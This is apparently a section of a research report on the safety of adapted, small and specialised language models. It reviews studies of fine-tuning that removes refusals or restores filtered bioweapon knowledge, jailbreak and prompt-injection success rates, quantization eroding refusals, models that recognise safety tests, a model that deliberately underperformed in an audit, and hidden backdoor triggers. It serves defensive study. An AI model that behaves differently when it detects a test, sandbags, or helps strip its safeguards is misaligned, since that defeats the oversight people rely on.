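Some adapted models specialise in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge serves both defence and attack. Cisco's small security model is one example. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a version trained to reason step by step and compare it with general models on ten security tests. The table gives scores out of 100 on three of them.

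| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Cisco's 8B model | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching software flaws to known types of weakness | 53.1 | 75.3 | 68.4 | 72.8 |
| Identifying attack techniques from descriptions | 13.2 | 49.1 | 51.9 | 57.8 |
| Security questions that need several steps | 33.5 | 41.1 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

Domain training can clearly add a lot of ability to a small model. On the first test, which involved sorting flaws into types, Cisco's model beat every other model in the comparison, including GPT-5. This is an exception to the claim that a specialised small model is never better than what an attacker could already download. But sorting flaws mostly helps defenders decide what to fix, and a general open model with 70 billion weights beat Cisco's model on the other two tests.

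The ten tests consist of multiple-choice questions, classification and severity ratings, and none requires a model to break into anything. Cisco's results therefore don't show whether the training also made the model better at attacking systems. A security company that plans to publish a model like this would need to test that directly, for example with the kind of hacking puzzles that OpenAI used.

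Yang and colleagues tested whether the model would comply with 400 harmful requests, including some for malware. Cisco had included some safety examples in the training but had not given the model dedicated safety training. The model handled 54.25% of the requests safely by itself, 93.00% with standing safety instructions added to the prompt, and 98.25% when a guard model also checked the conversation. Those two protections work for a company that runs the model for its staff, but anyone who downloads the model can leave them out, so 54.25% is the relevant figure for deliberate misuse.

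### Models for biology

Some biology models learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than ordinary text. A model that predicts how a mutation changes a virus could help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Evo 2 is an open model of this kind, and its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. Earlier Evo models, trained with the same kind of exclusion, were poor at predicting the effects of mutations in those viruses.

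That protection is easy to weaken when other people have the missing data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. Even before fine-tuning, the models' internal activations contained some of the relevant signals, which a simple statistical method could read. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary from Princeton University's CITP, explains that harmful knowledge can persist in the hidden layers even when developers remove dangerous sequences before training.

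GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving data out of a model's training slows attackers down but doesn't stop them, and that general language models can now help people undo this protection. A laboratory that adapts a model protected this way to its own virus sequences may have a good reason, but its version would have an ability that the developers deliberately withheld from the public one.

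NTIA similarly found in 2024 that no language model of the time gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, but warned that models trained on confidential or proprietary data in these fields might. That finding is out of date, since by July 2025 OpenAI was treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. The warning still describes the clearest case in which a company's own data makes an adapted model more dangerous.

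### Tools, insiders and stolen weights

Connecting a model to tools can make it more dangerous without changing its weights. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, giving DeepSeek V4 Pro access to biological design software raised its risk score from 0.276 to about 0.48. But when the software didn't measure the property the model was optimizing, the same model's score fell by 0.196. A company that connects its model to laboratory software or its own network should therefore test the whole system, because testing the model alone could miss most of the risk.

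Access to a company's model matters mostly for people who wouldn't look for a model elsewhere. A determined criminal can run an uncensored model at home, where nobody keeps a log, and has little reason to use an employer's assistant. But an angry employee, or a curious teenager on a customer-service page, may type a harmful request into whatever model is in front of them. For these users, the company's model can add risk even if it is weaker than many public ones, because they probably wouldn't have used a model otherwise.

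An insider may also want information that no public model has. If a company's assistant can look up unpatched flaws in the company's own systems, it could help someone attack those systems even if the model has no special hacking skill.

If someone steals the adapted weights, or the company publishes them, the company can no longer use its logs, usage limits, standing instructions and guard model to monitor or restrict how others use the model. Theft may also be easier than you would expect from the model's size, because a LoRA adapter can be less than 1% as large as the full model, and a thief can legally download the base model.

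What a thief gains from stealing a model's weights depends on the training data. Weights trained on discharge letters may reveal patients' details but are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Weights trained on unpublished virus research or on a security firm's private collection of software flaws could be dangerous. If the firm had kept its collection in a retrieval store instead of training on it, stealing the weights alone would not expose it.

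The loss is also permanent. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article on terrorist misuse, points out that the developer of a closed model can restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a file that others have copied. A company can take a faulty private model out of use as long as it has the only copy.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Refusals suppress dangerous knowledge but don't remove it from the model. A developer can also try to keep a model from learning it by removing it from the pretraining text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out knowledge related to biological threats.

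The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by cutting every one that contained at least two terms from a list. A more selective version passed some of the suspicious documents to a small classifier, which decided what to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models knew far less about the target topics and did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

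The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected after pretraining. They also still lacked the knowledge after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, while a protection added after pretraining quickly stopped working. This second result is particularly useful for organisations that adapt models, because harmless training can't uncover knowledge the model never learned.

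Each attack of ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Finding the right text would be harder for an attacker, but a company with hazardous documents already has it.

Filtering also fails when the prompt contains the information. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could often have read the same passage without a model's help. That is true of public papers, but a private document store could contain hazardous material that the user had no other way to find. Another method, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, blocked these answers. No combination of methods the team tried withstood fine-tuning together with text supplied in the prompt.

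The tests covered factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm. The team used cleaned-up versions of the original multiple-choice test because always picking the longest answer on the original scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It filtered some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After the same training to remove refusals, the two did about equally well on biology tests. Halving a dataset still leaves a lot to learn from, and the two models may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence against thorough filtering. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing an entire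 scientific field gives more durable protection than removing a narrow topic or examples of bad behaviour. A developer can hardly remove all of cybersecurity without making the model useless to defenders.

### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to alter for harmful purposes. TAR, a well-known method, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses harmful requests after an attack. Developers often report that such defences withstand attacks lasting thousands of training steps. According to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

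In the broadest comparison, Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering. They searched for the most effective settings for each kind, then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. Tampering could raise every model's score above 0.74 while preserving at least 90% of the model's general accuracy. The table shows results for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without two of the defences.

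| Version | Highest harm score after tampering | General accuracy before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 18% |

TAR reduced the harm score somewhat, but it also cut the model's general accuracy by more than half. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Few companies would start from such a model.

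The larger model wasn't safer either. In a smaller set of tests, Llama 3 70B reached a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same type of attack.

Some defences did better against weak attacks that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. One called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score under these attacks from 0.56 to 0.07, but it lowered the pretrained-only Llama-3-8B's score from 0.56 to just 0.41. Booster might help a company whose data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but it failed against the full-strength attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that such defences can also fail against simpler methods that need fewer resources.

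### Recorded misuse

The strongest evidence of harm from altered open models involves images. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to investigations that Casper and colleagues cite.

There is much less evidence of harm from adapted language models. Researchers have found open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Thousands of models without refusals are also public, which shows that people want them, but many users may have harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction or avoiding needless refusals. NTIA mentions a case in which Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details, but that is far from proof that the attack depended on the model.

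None of these cases involves a company's own domain model, such as one trained on contracts or medical letters. That fits the marginal-risk argument, since attackers have better options, but it is weak evidence because such misuse would be hard to detect. OpenAI could report on attackers who used its services because it can see what its users do. Nobody has that view of a model running on a private computer, and a company that discovers misuse of its internal assistant may prefer not to disclose it.

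## Are small specialised models easier to test and control?

Suppose a hospital wants a model to turn discharge letters into diagnosis codes. It could send the letters to a large general model that another company runs, or run its own model of 3 billion weights, trained only for this job. The second model would be small, specialised and under the hospital's control. These three properties affect testing in different ways, but most studies of small models vary only the size.

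### Where the advantages come from

| Possible advantage | Main source |
|---|---|
| Fewer dangerous abilities | Small size |
| Cheap repeated testing | Small size |
| Predictable inputs and outputs | Narrow job |
| A version that stays fixed | Holding the weights |
| Access to the model's internals | Holding the weights |
| A starting model for comparison | Adapting an open-weight model |

Small models often can't help much with harmful tasks, even when they answer. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on 59 chat models with up to 5 billion weights and two larger ones with 12 and 14 billion. Most of the weaker small families gave repetitive harmful answers, with repetition rates above 0.4, compared with less than 0.05 for the two larger models. One TinyLlama model, asked how to injure people, kept repeating generic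 phrases about sharp objects. Domain training can remove this safety advantage in the field it covers. For example, Cisco's 8-billion-weight security model beat GPT-5 at sorting software flaws.

Small models also take little compute to test many times. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested 150 models with only 1 billion weights each. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 6,226 prompts, nearly 19 million answers in all.

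Many mistakes are easy to spot when a model has a narrow job. If the hospital's model must return one of 400 codes, a simple program can reject anything else, and staff can run the model on old letters and compare its valid codes with the ones they assigned.

An organisation that holds a model's weights can keep using the same version. When Pal (2026) compared hosted and local models for *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Google had already retired its Gemini 1.5 models, and another service had set a date for removing Mixtral. A hospital with its own copy can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, but nobody else will fix that copy's faults.

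### Comparing a model before and after training

An organisation that has both the starting model and the adapted one can look for what the training changed, even without seeing the training data. The method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* works as follows:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of random web text that have nothing to do with the training.
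2. Record the activations halfway through each model's layers, at each of the first five tokens.
3. Subtract the starting model's activations from the adapted model's, and average the differences over all the texts. This gives one vector, d, for each position.
4. Insert d into a simple prompt and see which tokens become most likely.
5. Add a multiple of d to the adapted model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates whatever the training added.

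Averaging cancels the differences that depend on a particular text and keeps those present in every text. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking all the time, so this bias appears even on text about football. In one test, after researchers added the average difference, d, a model trained on risky financial advice answered an unrelated request by recommending high-growth stocks.

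The researchers tried this on 33 deliberately altered models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that saw the results and could ask the models five questions worked out the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The first agent also identified much of the detail for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

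These models were easier to inspect than most real ones would be. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the general topic. More realistic domain training left weaker traces, and broad chat training left few or none. Organisations often mix in general text to prevent forgetting, which can also make the model harder to inspect.

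Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' outputs instead. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the method computes

Δ(v, x) = score in the adapted model − score in the starting model

It then counts how often each token is among those whose scores increase most across many ordinary texts. This can detect a token whose score rises consistently but not enough for the model to write it. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training text. On models with deliberately planted biases, it found tokens related to only just over a third of the biases.

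Another method, described in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), compares the models as they write, and it recovered planted names and numbers word for word. If this also works on real records, someone who stole an adapted model could use it to extract private data. A method described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) finds the main directions in which training changed the weights and checks for them while the model runs. It blocked up to 100% of requests containing a hidden trigger, with less than 1% false alarms. That figure can't be compared with the agent's 91%, because this method classifies individual requests while the agent describes a whole model.

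A hospital knows that it trained on discharge letters, so it learns little from finding medical tokens. The comparison is more useful for an adapter from a stranger, because signs of an undisclosed topic would be a good reason not to use it. Finding no such signs is much weaker evidence in its favour. In one auditing exercise that Kocher and colleagues describe, a team had to find which of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and classified only one correctly.

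### Do small models recognise tests less often?

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves differently when the prompt looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers usually measure it by looking for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two kinds of prompt. A score of 0.5 means the separation is no better than chance, and 1.0 means it is perfect.

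*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that the signal of evaluation awareness grew steadily with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. But the main analysis left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, and included only one or two sizes from three of its four model families.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within two families and found no steady rise with size. For Gemma 2, the score fell from 0.756 at 2 billion weights to 0.586 at 27 billion. Qwen 2.5 scored 0.792 at 3 billion, 0.690 at 7 billion and 0.730 at 32 billion. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest score, 0.873, but when Manek asked it directly whether prompts came from a test, its usable answers were right only 50.8% of the time. Its activations contained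 a signal that the model didn't use in its answers.

A model's size may affect which clues it uses to tell tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to label prompts as one or the other and explain why. In models below 5 billion weights, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format or obviously artificial details. Near 12 billion weights, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved the purpose of the prompt or memories of known tests. Models' stated reasons don't always match how they reach an answer, but a second experiment supports the pattern. Rewriting prompts to look less like tests changed the label in 47% to 60% of cases for the smaller models and 39% to 48% for the larger ones.

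All six of these models had been asked to look for tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models, with 7 to 49 billion weights, without asking them to do so. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness of a test, although all six models in that paper had internal signals that separated tests from real conversations. In the Olmo 3 models, the signal was already present after pretraining and became stronger after supervised fine-tuning on instructions.

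It is also unclear how much the signal affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites some studies in which changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety, and another in which adding or removing written statements of that awareness had at most a small effect on open-weight models' answers. These studies give an organisation little reason to trust a small model's test results more than a large one's. A simple precaution is to write test prompts that look like real requests, including typing errors.

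### Size and resistance to manipulation

The usual first argument against small models is that people can easily manipulate them. The evidence for this conflicts, partly because some studies compare sizes within one model family and others compare models across families that were trained very differently.

*HarmBench* (2024), an influential early comparison, found no relation between size and resistance to attacks within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Resistance differed greatly between families, and the paper therefore attributed it mainly to training. However, its size comparison didn't cover the smallest models.

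Wang and colleagues also found almost no relation between size and average attack success across their 59 small models (some citations of the study give an earlier count of 63). The rank correlation was +0.11, where 0 means no relation. But this figure combines 15 families, so it doesn't show what happens when one developer makes a larger version of the same model. The next table compares sizes within families. The SimpleAdaptive attack puts a request into an elaborate template and searches for an ending that makes the model comply.

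| Model | Plain requests answered | SimpleAdaptive success |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 75.7% | 80.0% |
| StableLM 2 12B | 18.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.7% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.0% | 95.7% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 52.9% | 5.7% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 44.3% | 38.6% |

The larger models resisted plain requests better but were easier to manipulate with the elaborate attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smallest models can't follow a complicated prompt well enough for the attack to work, which protects them from it without making them good at refusing. The pattern doesn't hold for every attack. AutoDAN succeeded on 48.6% of requests to Qwen3 0.6B but only 10.0% of requests to the 14-billion-parameter version.

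Two comparisons from late 2026 also seem to disagree. Pal put 400 harmful requests inside published jailbreak templates and found that the attacks succeeded much less often on larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the success rate was 70.8% at 0.5 billion weights, 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. For Llama, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion.

These models differed in more than size. Pal ran the small ones locally in compressed form and reached the large ones through outside services, which used different settings and may have added their own filters. The small and large Llama models also came from different generations. Scoring errors probably don't explain the gap, because it remained large after Pal subtracted every incoherent reply. The range of sizes doesn't fully explain the disagreement with *HarmBench* either, because Pal saw a large fall between 7 and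 72 billion weights. The type of attack might explain it, because Pal used fixed templates while *HarmBench* included attacks tailored to each model.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion weights and concluded that size doesn't predict resistance to jailbreaks. The correlation was −0.64 (p = 0.12), which points towards larger models being safer. With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial effect. One of the seven models, Phi-4-14B, also served as the judge, and in a preliminary check a non-expert human labeller found much lower rates of harm than it did.

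Vulnerability may not rise or fall steadily with model size. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in three families were mid-sized, with 9 to 14 billion weights.

Safety often differs more between model families than between one size and the next in the same family. In Pal's test, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, had an attack success rate of 25.4%, while Mixtral, with 47 billion, had a rate of 41.0%. Training can also matter a great deal at a fixed size. Wang and colleagues found that MiniCPM 2B answered 18.6% of plain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but a version with added preference training answered 45.7%. *Code Red!* (2025) found that larger models gave fewer harmful coding answers, and suggests this could be because organisations able to train large models also have more money for safety.

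All of these are general-purpose chat models, so the results are evidence about size but not much about specialisation. The best evidence on both together is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which fine-tuned models of several sizes as narrow classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. Larger classifiers resisted attacks better on some tasks but not others, whereas resistance to harmful requests rose consistently with size in a comparison of general Qwen2.5 chat models. An organisation therefore can't assume that a larger starting model will make its specialised classifier harder to fool.

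A narrow job doesn't remove the problem either. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text a model has to read, against general models assessing notices to pilots. The attacks succeeded 53% to 64% of the time across seven models with 8 to 120 billion weights, with no clear relation to size. The hospital's coding model faces the same risk if someone can add text to a letter.

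Users can also ask for things outside the model's job. The booking-service models revealed customers' identifiers when asked philosophical questions, but they would have passed a test made up only of bookings. Specialisation gives testers a clear idea of normal use, but they still need to test requests outside it.

### Compression can change refusals

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on a laptop or phone. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so quantization rounds most of the weights. Organisations often check that the compressed model still writes well and assume that it still refuses the requests it refused before.

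*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points even though the quality measure stayed stable or improved. The table shows four of the nine, all using GPTQ, a 4-bit method.

| Model | Change in text quality | Change in refusals |
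|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Phi-2 | +3.2 points | −55.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 points | −20.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | −0.3 points | −12.3 points |

Even the two smallest losses are large enough to matter. Another popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six models, so bit count alone doesn't determine the size of the loss.

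Other results are mixed. In *MOMAT* (2026), compression raised attack success by 3 to 4 points for a 7-billion-weight model and slightly lowered it for a 13-billion one. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), in its review of earlier work, also mentions more consistent behaviour in larger models. But Wang and colleagues found that compressed Qwen2.5 models were slightly harder to attack than the originals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that the direction of the effect varies by model and method.

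These studies tested general models, and further training could change how compression affects a model, so an organisation would still need to test its own compressed file. Kadadekar also found that damaged models tend to start their refusals in more varied ways, which could serve as an early warning. A score based on this variation flagged all nine dangerous combinations and one borderline case, but Kadadekar developed it on the same data, so it may work less well elsewhere.

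### Many versions and nobody else watching

Testing one small model is cheap, but an organisation may have a lot of them. Suppose a company runs 20 specialised models, updates each three times a year and serves users in five languages:

20 × 3 × 5 = 300 tests a year

If the company runs 300 tests a year and staff read 100 answers per test at ten seconds each, they need about 83 hours. If each model comes in two compressed formats, the number of tests doubles. If the company treats any result with p below 0.05 as a warning, it should expect about 15 false alarms a year from 300 tests even if no model has changed.

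With one general model, the same schedule would need 15 tests, but each test would have to cover all 20 jobs. The saving would come mainly from not repeating the general safety questions for every model.

Using the same starting model for all 20 might reduce the work of finding attacks. Chang and colleagues safety-trained two copies of each pretrained model, changing only the order of the examples. The copies had almost the same weak points, with a correlation of 0.984 between the prompts that got past their refusals. The correlation was only 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of the pairs that shared pretraining and 27% of the pairs that were pretrained separately.

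A company could therefore search thoroughly for attacks on its starting model and try the successful ones on every adapted version. But domain training changes a model more than reordering examples does, so the weak points may change more than they did in this experiment. The company would also have to repeat the search whenever it changed its starting model.

A company running its own model would also have to watch for abuse itself. It would see only its own logs, while a large provider can compare suspicious requests from thousands of customers and may notice a new attack on one of them before it reaches the rest. If the model runs offline on employees' laptops or phones, even those logs may not exist, and the device may not have room for a separate guard model.

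### Limits on inputs, outputs and tools

A narrow job lets an organisation put strict limits around a model, and these work even if the model has no refusals left.

Input limits are the weakest of these controls when the model has to read free text. Wang and colleagues tried a filter that rejects improbable strings of text. It stopped nearly all attacks that add a nonsense ending to the request, but hardly affected attacks written in fluent English. Another defence, which splits words in unusual places, stopped more attacks but made one model read "identity theft" as "identify the ft". A similar mistake with a drug's name would be dangerous. Niloy and Rahaman tested a list of forbidden patterns on just 20 prompts, and it reduced the attack success rate on Mistral 7B only from 50% to 35%. The hospital can do better where a form has fixed fields, for example by accepting only a number for a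 patient's age.

Output limits are much stronger. Suppose a model sorts letters into "routine", "urgent" and "emergency". The program can set the probability p of every other answer to zero and rescale the rest:

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summed over the allowed answers u

A model that can only answer with a label from a fixed list, such as "emergency" or "routine", can't give anyone weapon instructions or a patient's phone number. An attacker may still be able to change its label from "emergency" to "routine", as attacks on spam classifiers can.

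Limiting the model to the allowed answers can also hide a failure. For example, a strange letter might lead the model to put 90% of its probability on writing an essay, 6% on "routine", 3% on "urgent" and 1% on "emergency". Rescaling the three allowed answers changes them to 60%, 30% and 10%, and the program returns "routine" without any warning. If the program also records their total before rescaling, here 10%, it can send letters with a low total to a person.

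Limits on a model's tools control what happens after it answers. A booking assistant might be able to look up the current customer's reservation and draft a refund, while a separate program blocks access to other customers' records and an employee approves the payment. Someone who manipulates the model can get it to draft an improper refund but can't move any money, as long as the employee reads each draft before approving it.

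The hospital could put the same limits on a large general model, so they are a reason to prefer narrow tasks over open-ended ones, whatever the model's size. The limits also don't stop a model from choosing the wrong code from the permitted list, which is the most ordinary risk. If the large model makes fewer of those mistakes, it could be safer for patients even though the small one is easier to inspect.

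## What preserves or restores safety after adaptation?

Strict output limits suit a model that only assigns codes, but an assistant that answers patients in free text still has to refuse some requests itself. An organisation can protect those refusals when it prepares the data, during training, after training or while the model runs. Seth and colleagues recommend changing the training if the organisation still runs it, and repairing the weights if it has only the finished model. If it can't do either, it can only add controls around the model.

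### Choosing the training data

If a few examples do most of the damage, removing them should protect the model. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, score each training example z by how strongly it would push the model away from refusing. Leaving out the optimiser's rescaling, the score is

score(z) = ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇s⟩

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on the example, and s measures safety on a single harmful request. We compute s as the model's score for opening its reply with "I" (as in "I can't") minus its score for opening with "Sure". If the product is positive, training on the example lowers s.

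The method first trains on all the data, tests the resulting model, and stops if it passes. Otherwise, it scores every example, which takes about as much computation as one pass of training, then removes the worst ones and trains again. If the new model is still unsafe or now performs its task poorly, the method adjusts the cut-off for removing examples. In Hu and colleagues' tests, attack success stayed below 6%, with little loss of task performance.

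Those tests mixed harmful examples into ordinary datasets, so the filters had something to remove. A hospital's letters may contain none. Fine-tuning on even the least dangerous Alpaca examples that Guo, Chen and colleagues could pick raised Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate above 50%. Filtering is therefore more useful to a company that suspects its data contains harmful examples than to one with clean records.

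### Mixing in refusals

A trainer can also add harmful requests paired with refusals to the domain data, so that the model is trained to refuse as well as to do the new task. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that adding ten refusals cut the attack success rate from 95.8% to 1.2%. When they trained on about 50,000 Alpaca examples, adding ten refusals only lowered the rate from 86.7% to 80.0%. That is only one refusal per 5,000 examples, so the result is weak evidence against mixing in general.

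The content matters too. Paramkusham's mixture made models less safe, probably because few of its examples were refusals.

Another low-effort measure changes only the prompt. The organisation trains the model without its standing safety instructions and adds them when the model runs. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this with mixing safety examples into the training data. They tested three models of 4 to 8 billion weights, using training data that was 5% to 25% harmful. After plain training, the models gave unsafe answers to 49.3% of harmful requests on average. Mixing in 100 safety examples reduced this to 28.2%, and the prompt change reduced it to 12.6%. These results fit the idea that models learn to tie new behaviour partly to the prompt format used in training.

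### Altering the gradients

SafeGrad, the method that Yi and colleagues propose, computes two gradients at each training step. One, g, comes from the domain data. The other, a, comes from a safety loss that measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's on a small set of safety examples. If the inner product g·a is negative, a step that improves the task would harm safety, so the method removes the conflicting part:

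g′ = g − (g·a / ‖a‖²) a

For example, let a = (1, 1) and g = (1, −3). Then g·a = −2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so g′ = (1, −3) + (1, 1) = (2, −2), which is at right angles to a. The method then adds a to g′, so every step also trains safety directly.

On the same harmful mixtures, SafeGrad reduced unsafe answers to 4.2%, while accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 94.8% to 94.4%. With just ten safety examples, unsafe answers stayed at 4.6%, compared with 31.5% using an ordinary loss on the refusal text. The full method used nearly four times as much GPU memory over time as plain training. A lighter version used about twice as much as plain training but was less effective.

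The advantage may be smaller for harmless data. When the training set contained no harmful examples, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02, so they were almost at right angles and there was little conflict to remove. In Springer and colleagues' theory, such an update can still damage safety later in training.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested several methods on harmless data. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples of each, and repeated the sequence with five seeds. Their safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, and their task score covers all three fields. Both scores are out of 100.

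| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeGrad did only slightly better than mixing on safety and slightly worse on the tasks, as one would expect if the gradients rarely conflict.

SafeAnchor finds the directions in the LoRA weights that most affect safe answers, and keeps most of the domain gradient out of them. It also penalises changes to the model's answers on safety examples. After training on each field, it tests refusals and retrains briefly if they have dropped by more than 5%, which happened 3 times in 15. The method made each training step about 18% slower and added roughly 17 minutes of checks per field. The result is strong, but it comes from the people who designed the method, and the combined score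 doesn't show how many refusals remained.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) protects activations instead of weights. It freezes the model and trains small edits that change an activation h to h′. A matrix P picks out the directions that carry refusal, and a penalty, ‖P(h′ − h)‖², discourages edits along them. The paper reports attack success close to that of the original models.

### When a defence makes things worse

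Vaccine is an earlier defence, meant for the developer's safety training, before anyone fine-tunes the model. As *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it looks for the small disturbance ε to the model's internal representations that most increases the loss on safety examples. It then trains the weights θ to keep that loss low despite the disturbance:

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_safety(θ, ε) ]

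A model trained with Vaccine should tolerate the drift that later fine-tuning causes. Guo, Wu and Yiu applied Vaccine once, before the medical training, and the final safety score was 58.9, compared with 43.6 without it. Vaccine did little against harmful data in *Safety Anchor* (2026), where Qwen2.5-7B's average harm score was 62.8 with Vaccine and 69.0 without a defence.

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a much worse result for training on harmless medical and financial data. The table gives attack success rates after training, compared with 4.5% before.

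| Defence | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| The paper's own method | 4.0% | 2.0% |

According to the paper, Vaccine perturbed the model along the gradient of the domain task's loss. Without harmful examples in the data, this pushed the model's representations towards harmful behaviour instead of preparing the model to resist such a push. SAP has a related weakness because it relies on a detector trained on harmful examples. The detector never activates on harmless data, so SAP's perturbations point in arbitrary directions.

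The original Vaccine recipe uses the loss on safety examples, not on the domain task. The 99% figure therefore seems to show a risk of using Vaccine during harmless domain training, and need not contradict the improvement when Guo, Wu and Yiu used it beforehand. The paper's own method also disturbs the model during training, but it searches for the disturbances that move the model's answers furthest from those of a frozen safe copy, and trains the model to resist them. A company that copies a defence from a study of poisoned data should first test it on its own harmless data.

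### Projecting the finished update

Safe LoRA repairs a LoRA update after training and needs no data. It uses the pretrained-only and chat versions of the starting model, and assumes that the difference between them shows which directions matter for safety. It treats each layer's update ΔW as follows:

1. Subtract the pretrained-only weights from the chat weights to get V.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
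3. Multiply the update by C. The result, CΔW, favours the directions that are strong in V.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW.
5. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

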